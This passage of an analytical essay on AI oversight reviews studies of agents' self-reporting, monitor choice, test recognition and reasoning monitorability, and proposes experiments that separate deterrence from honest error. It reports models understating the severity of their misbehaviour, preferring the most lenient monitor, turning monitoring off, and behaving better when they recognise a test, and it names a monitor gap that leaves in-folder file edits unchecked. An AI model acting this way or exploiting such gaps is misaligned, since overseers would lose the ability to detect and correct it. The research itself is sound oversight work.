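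When asked afterwards, the models reported seeing the hint in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* interprets the gap as deliberate omission. This is weak evidence of intent, because a direct question can lead a model to agree, and a model may notice a hint without counting it among its reasons.

### Choosing a monitor

In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) let models decide whether to report their own misbehaviour. They gave four models questions designed to provoke one of three kinds of misbehaviour, with 50 cases of each: giving in to a suggested answer, using a leaked answer, or tailoring advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age. The models could open a channel to an AI or human monitor, and had to say what they had done, how serious it was, and why they preferred that monitor. GPT-5 read each full session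 and judged whether the model had misbehaved.

When reporting was optional, models reported about 16% of the cases in which the judge found misbehaviour. As a monitor, self-reporting would thus detect misbehaviour at a rate close to the 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers. Requiring the models to use a monitoring tool raised the number of reports to 87% of the number of cases the judge found. Telling them that their evaluation depended on it raised this figure to 147%, so they must have reported cases that the judge had not flagged.

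Golchin and Wetter say that models never reported serious misbehaviour, but their appendix shows that models did file reports on 478 cases that the judge rated as medium or high severity. The models described 474 of these as low severity and never used the "high" label. An overseer would therefore have heard about these cases but could easily have ignored them.

Most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one and said it was more efficient or less of a burden, although nothing in the instructions suggested this. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter replaced the human monitor with three human reviewers, called junior, senior and lead, and described all the monitors identically. Models mostly chose the AI monitor or the junior reviewer, rarely the senior one and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models pick whichever monitor seems most lenient.

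That would be a strategic response that lowers *t*, but other explanations are possible. Sending a minor problem to a junior colleague is normal office behaviour, and the models had labelled nearly every problem as minor. The monitors also could do nothing in response to a report. Opening a channel produced only a confirmation, so no monitor ever treated the models more strictly than another. The analysis of these choices covers only the conditions that required or rewarded using the tools, because the models made too few reports in the others.

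Another result is harder to explain as politeness. In a version where the first two attempts to use the chosen tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs with two monitors, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20% to 24% of runs. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. Because these rates differ so much, an overseer can't assume that two models will respond to monitoring the same way, even if they belong to the same family.

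### Recognising a test

Golchin and Wetter cite earlier research showing that models often recognise evaluations, and suggest that contrived questions may make this easier. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also reported causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

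An agent that recognises tests looks safer than it is, and the size of the error depends on how often it recognises them. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its actions when it suspects nothing and never when it recognises a test. The overseer would measure a violation rate of 0.79%, close to the true 1%, if the agent recognised 20.6% of tests, but only 0.1% if it recognised 90%.

The rate at which agents recognise tests, like a monitor's detection rate, is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. An agent that suspects a test in 20.6% of tests and 20% of real tasks can barely tell them apart, and it will behave unusually well in a fifth of its real work too. If it suspects a test in only 0.1% of real tasks, its suspicions are very reliable. Developers who report how often models recognise tests should therefore also report how often they mistake real work for a test. Counts based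 on a model's written reasoning may also miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that a monitor can learn less from reading it. Golchin and Wetter summarise research on how this can happen when training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, which can teach the model to stop mentioning its misbehaviour there. Training on the final output alone sometimes has the same effect. Models find it harder to hide misbehaviour when they need written reasoning to solve the task, though some still manage it under strong pressure.

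When a model's reasoning becomes less informative, any monitor that relies on that reasoning has a lower detection rate. This isn't proof that the model is responding to the monitor, since reasoning can become harder to follow for other reasons, such as getting shorter. It also doesn't directly affect monitors that read only actions, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode.

### Violations as mistakes

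Kolt also objects that incentives address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense lacks the right motivation, while a customer service program that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence. If most violations by AI agents come from a lack of competence, *g* and *L* are irrelevant, because a larger penalty won't help the agent understand what the user wanted.

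Much of the evidence from ordinary work supports this. The coding agents in Anthropic's log overstepped because they guessed what the user meant, and all the failures in *ReplayRCA* were honest mistakes. Fixed error rates are a fair model for a given version of an agent that makes such mistakes, and the earlier detection calculations apply.

A monitor's rates can be fixed and still be poor if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. The rates also change when a developer trains the agent on the monitor's alarms, so the developer then has to measure *t* again on violations by the retrained agent.

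Overseers' records also overstate the evidence that violations are honest mistakes. Anthropic's 52 cases of overstepping include only those that somebody noticed, and an agent that had successfully adapted to the monitor would be noticed less often. Still, honest error is the better default explanation for a coding agent doing routine work, because it explains the known cases without further assumptions. It is a much less safe default where a violation raises the score that training rewards, or where the instructions state the payoffs. Some current models, including Sol and Nemotron, have followed stated payoffs very closely.

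### Telling the two apart

The obvious experiment is to tell an agent about a monitor and see whether it commits fewer violations. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether a note saying that a human auditor reviews every file change reduces shortcuts. A reduction would be consistent with deterrence, but the note might also make the agent check its work more carefully, which would reduce honest mistakes.

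Changing the announced false alarm rate would separate these explanations better. Suppose an experimenter tells two groups of agents that a monitor catches 80% of violations, but tells one group that it flags 1% of harmless actions and the other that it flags 50%. Both groups have about the same reason to be careful. But if deterrence is at work, the second group should violate more, because the largest gain the monitor deters falls from 0.79*L* to 0.30*L*. Rizzolli and Stanca found this effect in their theft game.

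The wording of a rule provides another test. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out competing theories of why people comply. If agents weigh penalties against gains, compliance should depend on the size and likelihood of the penalty, not on how the rule is phrased. If they respond to legitimacy, it should matter who issued the rule. The paper also mentions a study in which a daycare centre began fining parents who arrived late, and lateness increased because parents treated the fine as a price. An AI agent that broke a rule more often after being told of a small penalty would show the same pattern, which neither deterrence nor honest error predicts.

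The location of violations can also help an overseer tell mistakes from adaptation to the monitor. Mistakes should be most common in difficult or ambiguous tasks, whether or not the monitor covers them, while an adapting agent's violations should be most common where the monitor is weak and the gain is high. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project folder, so a shift of violations from commands to edits after the monitor was switched on would suggest adaptation. This comparison works only if the monitor records alarms without blocking anything, because an agent whose command is blocked has to try something else even if it isn't trying to evade the monitor.

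The results of the violations also help show whether they were mistakes. Mistakes should often spoil the agent's own task, as when it deletes a file it needs later. If nearly all violations raise the agent's score, training has probably rewarded them.

These comparisons need a lot of data when violations are rare. Suppose an announcement halves the violation rate from one in 10,000 actions to one in 20,000. An overseer who could identify every violation would need about 470,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. An overseer who only counted monitor A's alarms would need about 100 million. If the rate instead fell from 1% to 0.5%, 4,700 perfectly labelled actions per group would be enough. Researchers therefore have good reason to use tasks that often provoke violations, although these are also the tasks that a model is most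 likely to recognise as tests.
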